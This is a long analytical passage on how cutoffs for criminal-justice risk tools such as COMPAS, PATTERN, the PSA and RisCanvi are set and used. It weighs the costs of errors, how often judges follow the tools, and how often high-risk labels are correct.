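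Wheeler suggests a related method, which bases the cutoff on how many crimes by released defendants the public will tolerate. In a sample of just under 3,000 cases from the ProPublica data, his model predicted 1,200 crimes if every defendant went free. Holding the total to 200 meant detaining 1,500 people, with a cutoff at 36 percent. Whoever chose that limit would be treating one detention as about as bad as 0.36 of a crime. Wheeler warns that the model greatly overestimated the number of crimes, but his graph usefully shows predicted crimes and detentions together to the people who must choose.

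He also points out that selective labels make it hard to judge a detention policy by its false positives, since an agency can only estimate how many of its detentions were unnecessary. The same problem affects accuracy, Youden's index and the PPV.

A *legal standard of proof* could serve as the cutoff. *Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes*, a guide from the think tank R Street, lists the standards for preventive detention from highest to lowest: "proof evident, presumption great", clear and convincing evidence, preponderance of the evidence, and judicial discretion. Preponderance means more likely than not, so using it as the cutoff would treat the two errors as equally bad. Lawyers sometimes put clear and convincing evidence at around 75 percent, and no Broward decile has a reoffence rate that high. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than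 for one innocent person to suffer would imply a cutoff of 91 percent. But as *Dangerous Defendants* (Mayson, 2018) notes, Blackstone was writing about punishment, and he accepted much more error in preventive restraint without giving a ratio.

Borrowing these standards raises a deeper difficulty, because they govern how sure a judge must be of a fact, and that fact may itself be a risk. A judge can have clear and convincing evidence that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of committing an assault, but the standard of proof does not settle whether 20 percent is enough. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary of *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, its authors knew of no statute or court that had tied a numerical probability to a defined period.

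### Asking officials for the ratio

One way to set the costs of error is to ask the people who will use the forecasts, as Berk, Sherman and colleagues did in Philadelphia for *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (2009). The city's probation department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer had 150 to 200 of them, most of whom reported once a month. The department wanted to identify those likely to be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years, so that it could place them in a special unit with closer supervision and more services.

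Only 322 of the 30,000 people used to build the model, or 1.1 percent, faced such a charge. A forecast that nobody would face one would have been right about 99 percent of the time but useless. The researchers therefore talked with officials several times about how serious each kind of error was. The officials considered missing a murderer very serious but were not much troubled by false alarms, since extra services might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed them for a number, they broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, the department reasoned that a death is worse than giving someone more supervision than they needed.

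A ratio of 10 gives a break-even probability of 1/11, or 9 percent, which is about eight times the average risk in Philadelphia. Taken literally, the ratio means that eleven needless placements are worse than one missed murderer, which seems to undervalue a life. The ratio is easier to defend if supervision rarely prevents a murder. Under the intervention rule, C_FN / C_FP equals e × H / C − 1, so if the unit prevented one murder in 20, a ratio of 10 would make a murder 220 times as bad as a placement. The officials gave no such breakdown. Their ratio applies to supervision and services, so an agency could not reuse it to decide whom to jail.

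In Berk and Elzarka's *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019), by contrast, officials provisionally set the ratio at 1 to 1 for every kind of error, so that missing a violent offender would nominally count the same as wrongly predicting violence. The study covered 300,000 people arraigned in a large American metropolitan area. After release, 57 percent had no new arrest, 33 percent were arrested for a non-violent crime and 10 percent were arrested for a violent crime.

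Their "cost ratio", however, is the number of one kind of error divided by the number of the other. If a tool makes 500 misses and 250 wrong labels, they say using it implies that a wrong label is twice as bad as a miss. The ratio in the break-even formula is different because it depends only on the people at the cutoff. In Broward, a cutoff of 8 gives about 1,560 misses and 400 wrong labels, so by their definition a wrong label would be almost four times as bad as a miss. The break-even formula gives a factor of 1.0 to 1.6.

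The study's results also show the difference between balancing the numbers of errors and treating errors as equally serious. Of the people the model predicted would be arrested for violence, only 21 percent of white people and 23 percent of black people were. If every error had been treated as equally serious, the model should have predicted violence only for people for whom it was the most likely of the three outcomes, so at least a third of them should have been arrested for it. Balancing the numbers of errors in effect treated missing a violent offender as more serious than raising a false alarm. Officials who agree to a "1 to 1" ratio need to know whether it refers to the numbers of errors or their seriousness.

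### What risk justifies detention

In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed the government to detain a defendant before trial when its interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty, but did not specify how to weigh the two. Legal scholars have tried to work out the costs of detention directly. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, lists the costs and benefits this comparison should include and finds gaps in the evidence about their size.

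Mayson, a law professor, gives an example in which ten defendants each have a 10 percent chance of committing an aggravated assault before trial. Detaining one felony defendant for the usual period costs about $40,300, including the estimated value of his freedom, so detaining all ten costs $403,000. Detaining them all should prevent one assault, which costs society about $119,812. The break-even risk is 40,300 / 119,812, or 33.64 percent.

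The second decimal place suggests more precision than the estimates support. Mayson cites estimates of the cost of an assault ranging from about $15,000 to $161,000. At the upper end, the break-even risk falls to 25 percent. At the lower end, it is above 100 percent, so detention would not be worthwhile even for someone certain to commit an assault. The estimate of the value of freedom is also doubtful, because it is based on what defendants paid to get out on bail, and many of them had little money. Mayson adds that detention leads some people to plead guilty who otherwise would not have, a cost the example leaves out.

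Even the lower figure of 25 percent is well above the risk of the people these tools can identify. Mayson reports that people whom the widely used Public Safety Assessment flags for violence have about an 8 percent chance of arrest on a violent charge within six months. People whom a Florida tool rates high risk have a 16 percent chance of arrest for any offence in the same period.

Mayson's main argument, which doesn't depend on dollar values, is that the risk needed to detain a defendant should be the same as for anyone else. She asks readers to imagine a state that screens everyone who visits its motor vehicle office and detains those with a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, but an unconvicted defendant with the same risk is no more dangerous than a driver detained this way. Mayson finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat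 them differently. Having to find and arrest the driver first would raise the break-even risk only from 33.64 to 34.39 percent.

This "parity principle" tests consistency but does not produce a number. Mayson proposes that severe restraints require at least a substantial likelihood of serious violent crime within six months, but leaves open whether "substantial" means 5, 30 or 60 percent. Some scholars reject all such detention, at any cutoff, because it treats responsible adults as if they could not choose to obey the law.

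Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, tried to measure the harms of jail and crime without converting them into money. A dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so surveys that ask what people would pay to avoid a crime partly measure their wealth. The researchers instead asked people to compare time in jail with being a victim of burglary, robbery or serious assault. Stevenson describes the procedure on UVA Law's podcast *Common Law* (S4 Ep 7). Respondents to the online survey first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a victim of crime. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and being burgled, and the jail term changed with their answers. Finally, they stated how much time in jail would be as bad as the crime.

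The questions were about the respondents themselves, because the researchers expected people to care less about the suffering of a stranger in jail, whom they might assume had done something wrong. The median answers were:

| Crime | Equally bad time in jail |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Serious assault | 1 month |

The intervention rule now measures the harm of detention by its length and the harm of a crime by the equivalent time in jail. A month's detention breaks even only if it prevents, on average, one serious assault. *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* (The Appeal, 2021) puts the break-even risk for two weeks' detention at about 50 percent. It compares this with the validation study of COMPAS in Broward County, in which 2.5 percent of the highest-risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. Jailing 200 such people for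 a month would prevent about five violent crimes, and the harm of detention would be 40 times the harm avoided.

People may be poor judges of experiences they have never had. The survey offers some reassurance, since nearly a third of respondents said that they or a loved one had been incarcerated, another third reported experience of crime, and both groups gave almost the same median answers as everyone else. The answers also varied little by race, sex or class. However, Inquest's *Choosing Freedom* reports that two other researchers, Bambauer and Roth, used a similar method and found women more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. The article, which all four researchers wrote, also acknowledges that the method leaves out harm to families and the wider community.

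Using medians is also a problem because total harm has to be calculated from averages. A minority who dread assault far more than jail would raise the average without changing the median. Harm also may not grow evenly with time in jail, since a person may lose a job after three days and a longer stay would not add to that loss.

None of these objections seems strong enough to overcome a 40-to-1 ratio of harm done to harm prevented. If only half of violent crimes led to an arrest, detention would prevent twice as many crimes as estimated, but it would still do 20 times as much harm as it prevented. The researchers count a defendant's suffering in full because the law presumes him innocent and forbids punishment before trial. They concede that many people feel an arrested person deserves less concern than a potential victim, and that this intuition is sometimes hard to dismiss. But even if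 the defendant's suffering counted for only a tenth as much, detention would do four times as much harm as it prevented.

The omission of murder, rape and domestic violence matters more. Stevenson and Mayson left out murder because almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered, so the answers would mean little. But a very small risk of a very great harm can outweigh a month in jail. Suppose a murder is as bad as 50 years in jail, or 600 months. Detaining someone for a month would then prevent as much expected harm as it causes if their risk of committing murder that month were 1 in 600, or 0.17 percent. Philadelphia's probationers were charged with murder or attempted murder at a rate of about 0.05 percent a month, so a group with four times the average risk, or 0.2 percent, would exceed that threshold if attempts counted as heavily as killings. The survey is strong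 evidence against jailing people to prevent burglaries, robberies and most assaults, but it can't support the claim that virtually no one is dangerous enough to detain.

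## How agencies set their cutoffs and how officials use the labels

Official documents rarely justify a cutoff by weighing the harm from false positives against the harm from false negatives. When the US Justice Department set the risk levels for federal prisoners, it started from the average reoffence rate. Virginia's legislature started from the share of people it wanted to keep out of prison. Most of these labels are only advice, and judges reject it often enough that a cutoff can have much less effect than its designers intended.

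### Federal prisons

PATTERN, the federal prison risk tool, has separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. The First Step Act, the 2018 law behind it, requires prisons to class everyone as minimum, low, medium or high risk. The researchers Hamilton and Duwe developed the first version of PATTERN from the records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015. Within three years, 47 percent of them had been arrested again or returned to federal custody, and 15 percent had been arrested for violence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* explains that the researchers set the cutoffs at fractions or multiples of these base rates.

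| Level | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | up to about 10% | up to about 5% |
| Low | up to about 24% | up to about 12% |
| High | from about 80% | from about 33% |

The researchers tested nearly a dozen sets of cutoffs, and the department describes this one as a balance between public safety and making as many prisoners as possible eligible for early-release credits. But the limit for low general risk is half the average reoffence rate, which has no particular connection with either aim. If released prisoners as a group became twice as likely to reoffend, the same method would double the rate that counts as low.

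The boundary between low and medium risk matters most to prisoners. Eligible prisoners at any level can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15 days and can use their credits to move early to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release. Medium-risk and high-risk prisoners have to petition the warden before using them. The violent scale can override the general one, so a prisoner needs a low result on both.

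In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cutoffs on the general scales and left those on the violent scales unchanged. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022), the change was meant to let more prisoners earn credits, reduce racial disparities in the risk levels, and keep protecting the public. The report also gives the reoffence rates on either side of each cutoff, based on people released in the 2016 and 2017 fiscal years.

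| Scale | Low ends at | Low | Medium | Minimum and low together | Medium and high together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 39 points | 32.7% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 73.1% |
| Women, general | 38 points | 35.4% | 61.6% | 25.7% | 65.7% |
| Men, violent | 24 points | 9.2% | 20.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| Women, violent | 11 points | 7.6% | 19.4% | 4.4% | 21.4% |

The new standard for low general risk is looser than the original one. Men in the low band reoffended at 32.7 percent on average, although the 2019 design had set the upper limit at 24 percent. This change can't be inferred from the point cutoffs alone. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' undated list, *Cut points used when calculating an inmates Risk of Recidivism*, ends the men's low band at 30 points instead of 39, but the two numbers are not comparable because different versions of the tool weight the same facts differently.

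Even these rates don't show which error the department considers worse. Men at the boundary should reoffend at a rate between the two neighbouring bands' rates of 33 and 63 percent. If that rate is the break-even point, a miss could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2 times as bad as a wrong label. Knowing the rate at each score near the boundary would narrow that range considerably.

The department estimated that the change would raise the share of men in the two lower levels from 44 to 55 percent, and the share of women from 78 to 83 percent. White men had been 1.76 times as likely as black men to be in those levels. The department puts the new ratio at 1.42, but the percentages it reports, 65.2 for white men and 43.1 for black men, give a ratio of 1.51.

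The rates were similar among people released in the 2019 fiscal year. The National Institute of Justice found that 31.4 percent of men in the low band and 58.9 percent in the medium band reoffended. The violent scale's override kept 1,597 men, or 4.5 percent, out of the lower group even though they scored low or minimum on the general scale. Prisoners can also move between groups during a sentence. About 40 percent of the men were in the lower group at their first assessment and 50 percent at their last. Growing older accounted for about a third of the average fall in men's general scores.

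The 2022 version of PATTERN was still the latest in January 2026, according to *Federal Prisons*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. PATTERN was still the official instrument that May, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026). The most recent revalidation, from August 2024, found that the overprediction for black prisoners was getting worse. GAO also found that prisons completed only about 75 percent of first risk assessments within their own 28-day limit. Late assessments can leave a prisoner with fewer credits, because the 15-day rate requires consecutive results of minimum or low risk.

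### Virginia's 25 percent

Virginia uses its instrument for people convicted of drug or property felonies for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend prison or jail. In 1994 the legislature asked the state's sentencing commission whether a risk tool could identify the lowest-risk 25 percent, so that judges could give them another sanction. The Virginia Code (2014) requires "due regard for public safety needs" but sets no acceptable reoffence rate.

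If an agency chooses what share of people to label high-risk, or has a fixed number of places to fill, that number alone determines the cutoff, whether people just below it reoffend at a rate of 10 percent or 40 percent. But the cutoff is then set in points, so the share of people below it can change from year to year.

The commission tried the tool in pilot courts from 1997 and extended it statewide in July 2002, with a limit of 35 points. The legislature then asked whether a higher limit could safely divert more people, and the commission raised the limit to 38 points in 2004. After a new study of reoffending between 2010 and 2012, the commission recommended one instrument for drug offences and another for larceny and fraud, because two instruments were more accurate than a single one.

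The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers 4,225 people assessed in the 2025 fiscal year. The tool recommended an alternative sanction for 49 percent of them, and judges gave one to 49.3 percent of that group, so about 24 percent of everyone assessed was both recommended for an alternative and given one. That is very close to the original target, but only because the tool recommended alternatives for twice as many people as the legislature intended and judges followed about half of the recommendations.

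"Alternative" is also a broad term. In about a third of these cases, the judge replaced the recommended prison sentence with a jail term of less than a year, so the person was still held in custody.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Arnold foundation introduced in 2013, divides the choice of cutoff between its developers and local officials. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, and needs no interview. The developers turned these facts into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a separate flag for violence. The flag has a fixed cutoff of 4 points out of 7. For example, a defendant gets 2 points if the current charge is violent, and 1 more if he is also 20 or younger.

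Flagged defendants have a higher risk than other defendants, but Mayson reports that only about 8 percent of those flagged are arrested for violence within six months. A judge who took the flag as a prediction of violence would therefore usually be wrong.

The two six-point scores have no official "high" band. Instead, each county's judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and other officials fill in a grid that sets a release condition for every combination of the two scores. One county might require weekly reporting from a defendant with a 4 on both scores, while its neighbour requires only a text message before each hearing. Defendants with identical scores can therefore receive different recommendations in different counties.

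This arrangement has an advantage because the people who set the conditions know what supervision is available and answer to local voters. But it works well only if they also know the local reoffence rates. Without those rates, a committee filling in the grid has to guess how likely someone with a score of 4 is to reoffend.

### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. It combines 43 facts about a prisoner into a predicted risk, then uses thresholds to divide prisoners into low, medium and high levels. The prisons' psychologists, social workers and lawyers consult the level when they write the evaluations that judges use when deciding on parole and prison conditions.

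The outcome is narrower than in the American tools. A person counts as a reoffender only if a court sentences him to prison for a new crime and he enters prison within five years of release (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). This avoids counting arrests that don't end in a conviction. It also excludes people who return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, which can happen when courts are slow.

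Applying these rules by hand takes so long that officials do it irregularly. The current model was trained on only about a thousand releases. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that reproduced the official results for 2010 to 2015, then used it to classify 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, 39 percent of which were followed by reoffending. They also built models that were more accurate than the current one, but similarly accurate models sometimes classified the same prisoner differently.

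An outside audit in 2024 found that RisCanvi missed many reoffenders and had different false positive rates for Spanish citizens and foreigners. The number of missed reoffenders depends partly on where the thresholds are set. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes such tools as high-risk systems and requires them to be suitably accurate and consistent, but it leaves officials to decide how many missed reoffenders are acceptable.

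### How often judges follow the recommendation

A cutoff affects people only if officials act on the label. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of risk tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail, and made release without a cash payment the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, compared bail decisions before and after the law. If judges had always followed the default, about 90 percent of defendants would have gone free immediately without paying, but only 29 percent did. The share released before trial rose slightly at first, then gradually fell back as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose.

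Such a comparison can't fully separate the law's effects from those of other changes in Kentucky. But the gap between 90 and 29 percent doesn't depend on the comparison, and it is far too large to attribute to a few resistant judges.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares Kentucky cases in which judges received an explicit recommendation with cases in which they did not. It finds that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail noticeably more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that the official tool recommended release. A label can therefore change a decision without giving the judge new information about the defendant.

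*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges in Virginia sentenced people with low scores more leniently and people with high scores more severely. But the published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration. One reason was that judges often gave young defendants shorter sentences than their scores suggested. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many judges also consider them less to blame. The shorter sentences were not necessarily a mistake, because the instrument measures only risk and a sentence is also supposed to reflect what the person deserves.

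The Associated Press' *Reports* (2018) describes findings from the University of Virginia that thousands of low-risk people had not been diverted to alternatives such as probation or drug treatment. Judges also face practical obstacles, since they can't send someone to a treatment programme that doesn't exist locally, wherever the cutoff is. The commission's measure of agreement doesn't show these cases, because a judge who imposes the usual prison term when the instrument recommends an alternative still counts as following the guidelines. Judges could therefore reject half of the recommendations for eligible drug offenders and the agreement rate for that group could still be 89 percent.

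The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, which began in 2017. Researchers calculated the scores and the recommendation for every defendant, but the judge saw them only in cases chosen by case number, in effect at random. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests and compared two choices, cash bail and release on a signed promise to return.

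| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25% | 26% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% |

Seeing the PSA moved the judge's decisions closer to its recommendations, towards cash bail in some cases and away from it in others. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the share of defendants who received cash bail barely changed. The judge also did not become measurably better at telling which defendants would get into trouble. If the judge had always followed the PSA's recommendations, more people would have received cash bail unnecessarily.

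The first row of percentages also shows that a compliance figure alone can overstate a tool's effect. The judge agreed with the PSA in 76 percent of cases after seeing it and in 70 percent without seeing it. The tool therefore increased agreement by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. The trial covered one county, and a different grid or a stricter rule about departures could produce a larger effect.

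Prison staff in Catalonia seem to defer to their risk tool, RisCanvi, much more than officials in Virginia defer to theirs. *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with RisCanvi's level in only about 3 percent of cases. As with Virginia's figure, nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same level without the tool. But the rate is low enough to suggest that RisCanvi's thresholds often determine the final level, while Virginia's serve more as a starting recommendation.

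An agency should therefore consider how judges are likely to respond when it sets its cutoff. If judges divert only half of the people a tool recommends for diversion, the costs and benefits calculated for the full group will be about double the actual ones. The error could be larger if judges tend to reject the recommendation for a particular group, as they did for young defendants in Virginia.

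### What readers take "high risk" to mean

A judge who sees only a label such as "high risk" has to estimate the probability of reoffence himself. Hilton, Carter and colleagues (2008) found in *Does Using Nonnumerical Terms to Describe Risk Aid Violence Risk Communication?* that even forensic clinicians, who use such terms at work, often disagreed about what they meant. Official practice doesn't help much, because agencies use the same words for very different reoffence rates.

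The *Appendix B* key to the IPPI-RAT, a US military tool for partner violence, is unusual because it lists a rate beside each label. Two scales in England and Wales also define their bands by probability. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS) predicts reoffending of any kind, and the Risk of Serious Recidivism tool (RSR) predicts serious offences.

| Label | Rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RSR, "high" | 6.9% or more | Serious offence within two years |
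| PSA, violence flag | about 8% | Arrest for violence within six months |
| PATTERN for men, "low" | about 33% | Any arrest or return to federal custody within three years |
| IPPI-RAT, "high" | about 1 in 3 | New incident causing physical injury |
| OGRS, "high" | 75 to 89% | Any proven reoffence within two years |

A one-in-three chance is labelled "low" in a federal prison, where the outcome is an arrest, and "high" on a military base, where the outcome is injuring a partner. The difference can make sense, because injuring a partner is worse than many of the things that lead to an arrest. But the label then combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, and a reader who sees only the label can't separate them. *The Case Against Categorical Risk Estimates* (Scurich, 2018) makes the related objection that whoever sets the cutoff for "high" has judged how much risk is too much,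 and that this judgment belongs to the court or the legislature, not to the test's developer.

Replacing the words with rates would solve this problem, but people also misread numbers. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When the report gave a 20 percent chance of violence, 21 percent refused. The share was 41 percent when the report expressed the same risk as 20 of every 100 similar patients being violent, probably because this wording makes the violent patients easier to picture.

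Another experiment is less favourable to reporting rates. In *Same Score, Different Message*, Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues (2014) gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a description of a sex offender with either a low or a high score on a standard test. Those who read a category, such as "high", rated the high-scoring man as the greater risk, but those who read a reoffence rate did not rate the two men differently. Without a comparison, a lay reader may not know whether a 20 percent rate of sexual reoffending is ordinary or alarming.

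Categories are also hard to avoid. A probation service with two kinds of supervision has to divide people into two groups, and staff with 150 cases each can't design a separate plan for every percentage. Merging scores into groups also makes the reoffence rates steadier. These are good reasons to sort people, but the service doesn't have to call one group "high risk". It could name each group after how its members are supervised, such as "weekly meetings" or "no extra conditions".

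The most useful form would give both the group and the rate, with the average for comparison. For a Broward defendant who scored 8, it could read: "Of 100 people with this score, about 61 faced a new charge within two years. The average for all defendants was 36." The IPPI-RAT key comes close, but it gives neither an average nor a follow-up period. No trial has shown that judges make better decisions with such a form, and the Dane County results are a reason not to expect too much. But a judge who disagreed with the agency's cutoff could at least see the rate and apply a different cutoff.

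## How often a high-risk label is correct

Probably around one in ten defendants labelled "high risk of violence" commit a violent crime while awaiting trial. Violence in the months before trial is rare, so it remains unlikely even among defendants given a moderately informative high-risk label. A judge who reads the label beside a defendant's name may wrongly assume that most people with that label go on to commit a violent crime.

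### From the base rate to the PPV

Suppose a court assesses 10,000 defendants, of whom 300 (3 percent) would be arrested for a violent felony if released. The risk tool labels 40 percent of those 300 and 10 percent of the other 9,700 as high-risk, so the label's likelihood ratio is 4. The label is correct for 120 defendants and wrong for 970, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 120 / 1,090, or 11 percent.

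Multiplying the odds of violence before the label, 300 to 9,700, by 4 gives the same answer. In general,

PPV / (1 − PPV) = LR × base rate / (1 − base rate)

An agency that wants a particular PPV can turn the formula round to find the likelihood ratio it needs:

LR needed = target PPV / (1 − target PPV) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

Epidemiologists have long used this relationship to explain why good medical tests produce many false alarms for rare diseases. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, by Marco Pollanen of Trent University, applies it to pretrial risk tools. At a base rate of 3 percent, a high-risk label needs a likelihood ratio of 97 / 3, or about 32, to be right half the time.

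| Base rate | LR needed for a PPV of 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen reports that between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony before trial in most American jurisdictions, and that current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. At a given base rate, the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given PPV is the same for a points scale, a neural network or a judge's hunch. Recalibration can't help because it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. When the outcome is common, a much lower ratio is enough. If 25 percent of defendants are rearrested for any offence, a likelihood ratio of 3 gives a PPV of 50 percent.

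The range of 2 to 6 is less certain than the formula. Pollanen calculates one likelihood ratio directly, for COMPAS in Broward County, and otherwise relies mainly on published AUCs, which don't determine the likelihood ratio at any particular cutoff. Still, Mayson reports an 8 percent rate of violent arrest among people flagged by the Public Safety Assessment, which is what a likelihood ratio of about 3 would produce at a 3 percent base rate.

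Even a tool with a likelihood ratio well above the range can have a low PPV. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* describes OxMIV, a calculator that estimates the risk of violent crime among people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. OxMIV identified 62 percent of those who committed such a crime and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 10. Its PPV was 11 percent. Together, these figures imply that only about 1 in 80 patients committed a violent crime.

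Some published positive predictive values (PPVs) are much higher. A meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues, cited in *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations*, found a median PPV of about 41 percent for violence tools. A likelihood ratio of 4 would produce that figure in a group where 15 percent of people become violent, so the figure doesn't show how often a high-risk label is correct in a group where 3 percent do.

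### Why Broward has two answers

Two analyses of COMPAS's violence score in Broward give very different PPVs.

| | Pollanen | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4,743 | 6,454 |
| Base rate, violent reoffending | 17.3% | 11.4% |
| Violent reoffenders with the label | 39.6% | 52.9% |
| Others with the label (FPR) | 9.2% | 27.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| PPV | 47% | 20% |
| PPV projected to a 3% base rate | 12% | 6% |

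The base rates differ mainly because the samples include different people. Pollanen's sample has the same number of people as the public file that *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* criticises for omitting non-violent reoffenders. ProPublica calculated its own PPV from a fuller sample that included them.

The base rate explains less than a third of the gap in PPV. At a base rate of 17.3 percent, ProPublica's likelihood ratio of 1.9 would give a PPV of 28 percent. The rest of the gap comes from Pollanen's higher likelihood ratio, which has two likely causes. The first is the cutoff. ProPublica gave the label to everyone who scored 5 or more, 31 percent of its sample. Pollanen doesn't state a cutoff, but it is almost certainly higher, because the label covers only about 14 percent of his sample. The second is that Pollanen leaves out non-violent reoffenders, which removes many people with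 high scores who would have counted as false positives.

A German study, *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), suggests that the missing people matter a good deal. It used ProPublica's data on 11,777 people and found an AUC of 0.68 for the violence score. Of the 1,085 people with the highest raw scores, only 220, or 20 percent, reoffended violently. They were the top 9 percent, a more select group than Pollanen's 14 percent, so their PPV should have been higher if the samples were comparable. Shorter follow-up may explain part of the shortfall, since a sample this large must include people assessed late in 2014.

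ProPublica's 20 percent is probably too high as well, because its violence data contain the same kind of extra reoffenders as the general file. If the error was equally large, the corrected PPV would be about 15 percent.

Pollanen's projected PPV of 12 percent also depends on the likelihood ratio staying at 4.3 for a rarer outcome in another place. It might not, and even within Broward the 95 percent interval runs from 3.1 to 5.8. But even at 5.8, the PPV would be below 16 percent at a 3 percent base rate.

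The low-risk label looks far more reliable than the high-risk label, mostly because violent reoffending is uncommon. In ProPublica's sample, 92 percent of the people without the high-risk label did not reoffend violently, compared with 89 percent of the whole sample.

### How many people to detain

Pollanen converts the PPV into a "number needed to detain", which is how many labelled people a court must hold to prevent one violent offence:

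number needed to detain = 1 / PPV

With a likelihood ratio of 4.3, a tool gives 2.1 high-risk labels for each correct one at Broward's 17.3 percent base rate, 8.5 at a 3 percent base rate and about 12.5 at 2 percent. The measure comes from medicine, where doctors count how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit.

The formula assumes that detention prevents every offence the labelled people would have committed. If it prevents half of them, the number of people the court must detain to prevent one offence doubles. The base rate also covers the whole period before trial, which Pollanen puts at 6 to 24 months, while many detentions are much shorter. Suppose a labelled group has a 12 percent risk of offending over six months, spread evenly. Detaining everyone in the group for one month would prevent an offence by about 2 percent of them, so the court would need to detain almost 50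 people to prevent one offence.

Pollanen's base rates come only from defendants whom judges released, so the rate for all defendants may be higher and the likelihood ratio needed lower. Pollanen treats this as a sign that the analysis is conservative, but using only released defendants makes the requirement look too strict. Pollanen's better answer is that doubling the base rate from 3 to 6 percent would still leave a label needing a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be right half the time. Pollanen also cites a study of quasi-randomly assigned judges by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, in which releasing borderline defendants raised violent crime by about 0.5 percentage points. At that rate, preventing one violent crime would require detaining about 200 such defendants, though these were people on whom judges disagreed, not people with a high-risk label.

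How often a high-risk label needs to be correct depends on what the label leads to, and nothing in this arithmetic sets the minimum at 50 percent. Pollanen borrows that benchmark from the civil standard of "more likely than not" and doesn't propose it as a rule for detention. A defendant with a 12 percent risk of violence has four times the average risk of 3 percent, which may justify a weekly phone call even if it doesn't justify jail.

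Pollanen recommends against relying on a violence label for detention if its PPV is below 20 percent, but the paper does not derive this limit. It also proposes printing on each risk report how often the label is right and how many people a court would have to detain to prevent one offence. The sample notice gives the first figure as "approximately 1 in 9 times", based on an assumed likelihood ratio of 4 and base rate of 3 percent. An agency should replace both with values calculated from its own counts.

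### Raising the cutoff

A tool has no single likelihood ratio, because the value changes with the cutoff. An agency can therefore try to improve the PPV by labelling fewer people. For general reoffending in Broward, with the extra reoffenders removed, the results would be roughly these:

| Cutoff | Defendants labelled | Reoffenders missed | LR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43% | 37% | 1.9 | 52% |
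| 6 | 34% | 47% | 2.3 | 56% |
| 7 | 25% | 58% | 2.6 | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | 69% | 3.1 | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | 91% | 4.1 | 70% |

Moving the cutoff from 5 to 10 raises the PPV by 18 percentage points but leaves nine in ten reoffenders without the high-risk label. A higher cutoff does not always raise the PPV. Among white defendants, people who scored 10 reoffended slightly less often than the whole group who scored 8 to 10, so raising the cutoff from 8 to 10 would have slightly lowered the PPV.

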